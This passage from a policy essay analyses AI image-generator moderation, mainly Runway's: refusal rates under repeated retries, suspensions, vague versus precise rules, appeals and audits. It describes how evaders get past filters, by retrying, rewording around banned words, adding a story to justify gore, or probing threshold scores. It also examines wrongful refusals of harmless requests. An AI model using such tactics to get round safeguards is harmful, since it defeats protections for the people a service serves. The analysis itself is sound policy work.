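Both filters have the same refusal rate in a test that sends each request once, but the random one is much weaker against a persistent user. The randomness doesn't help honest users who give up after one refusal. If the system refuses a harmless request and a forbidden one 90% of the time each, an honest user who asks once has a 10% chance of success, while an evader who asks ten times has a 65% chance. Creel and Hellman's proposal to choose at random among several models has this weakness if users can retry.

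Repeated tries at the same request may not be independent. Suppose that a system always refuses 80 out of 100 forbidden requests and refuses each of the other 20 half of the time. Its overall refusal rate is still 90%, but trying each request ten times gets only about 20 of them through, not 65. Most of the refusals that Jordan repeated in August 2026 were stable, which suggests that current chatbots are closer to this second case.

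Providers can discourage retries by making them expensive. Runway used to refund developers' credits for blocked requests, but now charges as much for them as for successful ones. A user whose request has a 90% chance of refusal must pay for ten attempts on average to get one result, compared with 1.25 attempts if the chance is 20%. The charge therefore falls mainly on requests that the filter is likely to block, including harmless ones.

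Suspensions can be even more poorly targeted. Runway doesn't publish its limit, but suppose a service suspends users after five refusals. An evader with a 90% chance of refusal on each try has a 41% chance of success within five tries. An honest user who makes 200 harmless requests, each with a 3% chance of wrongful refusal, has a 72% chance of reaching five refusals and losing the account. Counting repeated attempts at the same refused request would be fairer than counting all refusals.

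The threat of suspension can also lead developers to add their own filters. Runway advises developers to moderate requests themselves, if necessary, before sending them. A cautious developer may block requests that Runway would have allowed.

### Precise rules and vague standards

*Rules versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes legal rules from standards by when someone works out the details. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule because lawmakers set the limit in advance, while a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard because a court decides afterwards what was unreasonable. Rules take more work to write, but people can learn and apply them more easily, so they are usually better for situations that occur often.

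AI systems receive a very large number of requests. If a precise rule costs $200,000 more to write than a vague one but saves one cent per request, it pays for itself after 20 million requests. Many providers have already done much of the work, because they need detailed instructions to train and test their filters, so publishing a readable version would cost them relatively little.

Vagueness has advantages too. Providers can't foresee every harmful use, and a precise rule can forbid harmless cases and miss harmful ones. A published line also tempts people to go right up to it, while a vague one may keep them further away. But vagueness mostly deters people who worry about breaking the rules. One Reddit user stopped trying new ideas after repeated warnings, whereas a determined evader would have tested the system.

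The legal philosopher Meir Dan-Cohen offers a subtler defence of withholding some rules from the public. In *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules* (1984), he separates rules for how the public should behave from rules for how officials should judge. He imagines a world of "acoustic separation", in which each group hears only its own rules. Lawmakers could then tell the public that threats are no excuse for committing a crime, so that people resist threats as firmly as possible. Judges could still excuse someone who gave in to a terrible threat.

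A provider could do the same by publishing a strict policy to discourage harmful requests and enforcing it with a lenient filter that allows borderline ones. This works badly for AI systems because users see the outcome of every request. People who ignore the policy soon discover the leniency, and those who obey it never ask for things the system would have given them.

### Runway's revised policy

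Runway's rules on violence had this problem. Its policy dated 6 March (Runway, 2026) banned "graphic violence" and gore such as dismemberment, without saying whether the ban covered fiction. It also warned that its list of prohibitions was "not exhaustive". A film-maker who read it might have concluded that a bloody sword fight was forbidden.

In November 2026 Runway revised the policy to bring it closer to what its systems did, according to gen-ai.news' *Closing the Gap Between Policy and Practice* (2026). It now allows sword fights, gunfights and horror scenes that are common in mainstream fiction. The firm limits remain, including those on sexualised images of minors, non-consensual scenarios and graphic gore without context.

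The change mainly benefits film-makers who had taken the old wording literally. People who had ignored it gain less, because they could already see what the system allowed. The exception for context is the easiest part to game, since supplying a story is much easier than changing what a picture shows. Runway can reduce this by also capping gore regardless of the story.

Runway also introduced a more structured way to report both acceptable content that it blocked and prohibited content that it missed. Users could already report wrongful blocks from the error message, and in the March policy Runway asked people to report prohibited content. Both kinds of report are valuable because complaints about refusals alone would push Runway towards a looser filter. People who want a looser filter could still send false complaints, so Runway needs to check reports before acting on them.

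### What else can providers disclose?

Worked examples and definitions are probably the safest things to publish. Adobe defines three levels of gore. Mild gore includes minimal blood and no dead bodies, moderate gore includes large amounts of blood and surface wounds, and graphic gore includes extensive, realistic wounds or mutilation, whether fictional or not. Someone trying to get round the policy learns little from this, because making a graphic picture moderate means giving up what they wanted. A provider could add examples from both sides of each boundary, such as a duel that ends with a cut cheek and one that ends with a severed hand.

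Lists of banned words are riskier to publish. Gao and colleagues recommend publishing them in full, which would have helped the user whose request for a "headshot" failed. But evaders can easily change their wording, so a published list would help them too. If publishing a list would make it useless, the provider should ask whether it was stopping many determined evaders before.

Gao and colleagues also want providers to state which rule a request may have broken and at which stage the system blocked it, so that users know whether the problem was the prompt or the finished picture. Showing the filter's exact score would be less wise, because users could see after each attempt whether they were getting closer to the threshold.

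Appeals are especially useful because they are easier for honest users, who can explain their requests truthfully, than for evaders, who have to draw a reviewer's attention to a forbidden request. But few AI tools provide instructions for appealing, and Gao and colleagues quote a user who waited five months to recover an OpenAI account.

Some companies accept complaints about individual decisions. Luma AI, which makes image and video generators, lets users appeal by sending the prompt, the date and an explanation of why the decision was wrong. OpenAI's *Why are Playground outputs misclassified as unsafe?* tells users of Playground, its testing tool, to click a thumbs-down icon beside a mistaken warning. Runway reviews feedback to improve its filter, but its *Why is my input getting content moderated?* rules out exceptions for particular accounts or subjects, whatever the user's intent. Runway's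 rule treats everyone alike and gives evaders no reason to invent excuses, but it also prevents a studio making a horror film from getting an exemption by honestly explaining its purpose.

An appeal also needs a reviewer who doesn't repeat the filter's mistakes. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that people whom Meta's AI had wrongly banned from Facebook or Instagram could often appeal only to more AI. Suppose 1,000 users appeal wrongful refusals. A reviewer who is wrong 10% of the time would reject 100 of these appeals, while a second model that repeats 80% of the first one's mistakes would reject 800.

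With change logs, users would know when what they had learned from past use no longer applied. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, found Runway's March policy still in place on 21 October 2026. Such tracking detects new wording but not a retrained filter, so providers would have to log changes in enforcement themselves. They could announce, for instance, that a filter now allows more stage combat without explaining how it recognises stage combat, which wouldn't help evaders much.

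Auditors can examine details that would be risky to publish. A researcher who sends borderline requests 20 times each may now look like someone trying to get round the policy and lose the account. A provider could give approved auditors an account exempt from suspension, access to a fixed version of the system, and records of which layer blocked each request. The auditors could then publish rates of wrongful refusal by subject and language, and how often two wordings of the same request get the same decision. They could report specific gaps in the safeguards to the provider first, so that it has time to fix them. But if the provider also chooses and pays the auditors, they may hesitate to publish embarrassing results.
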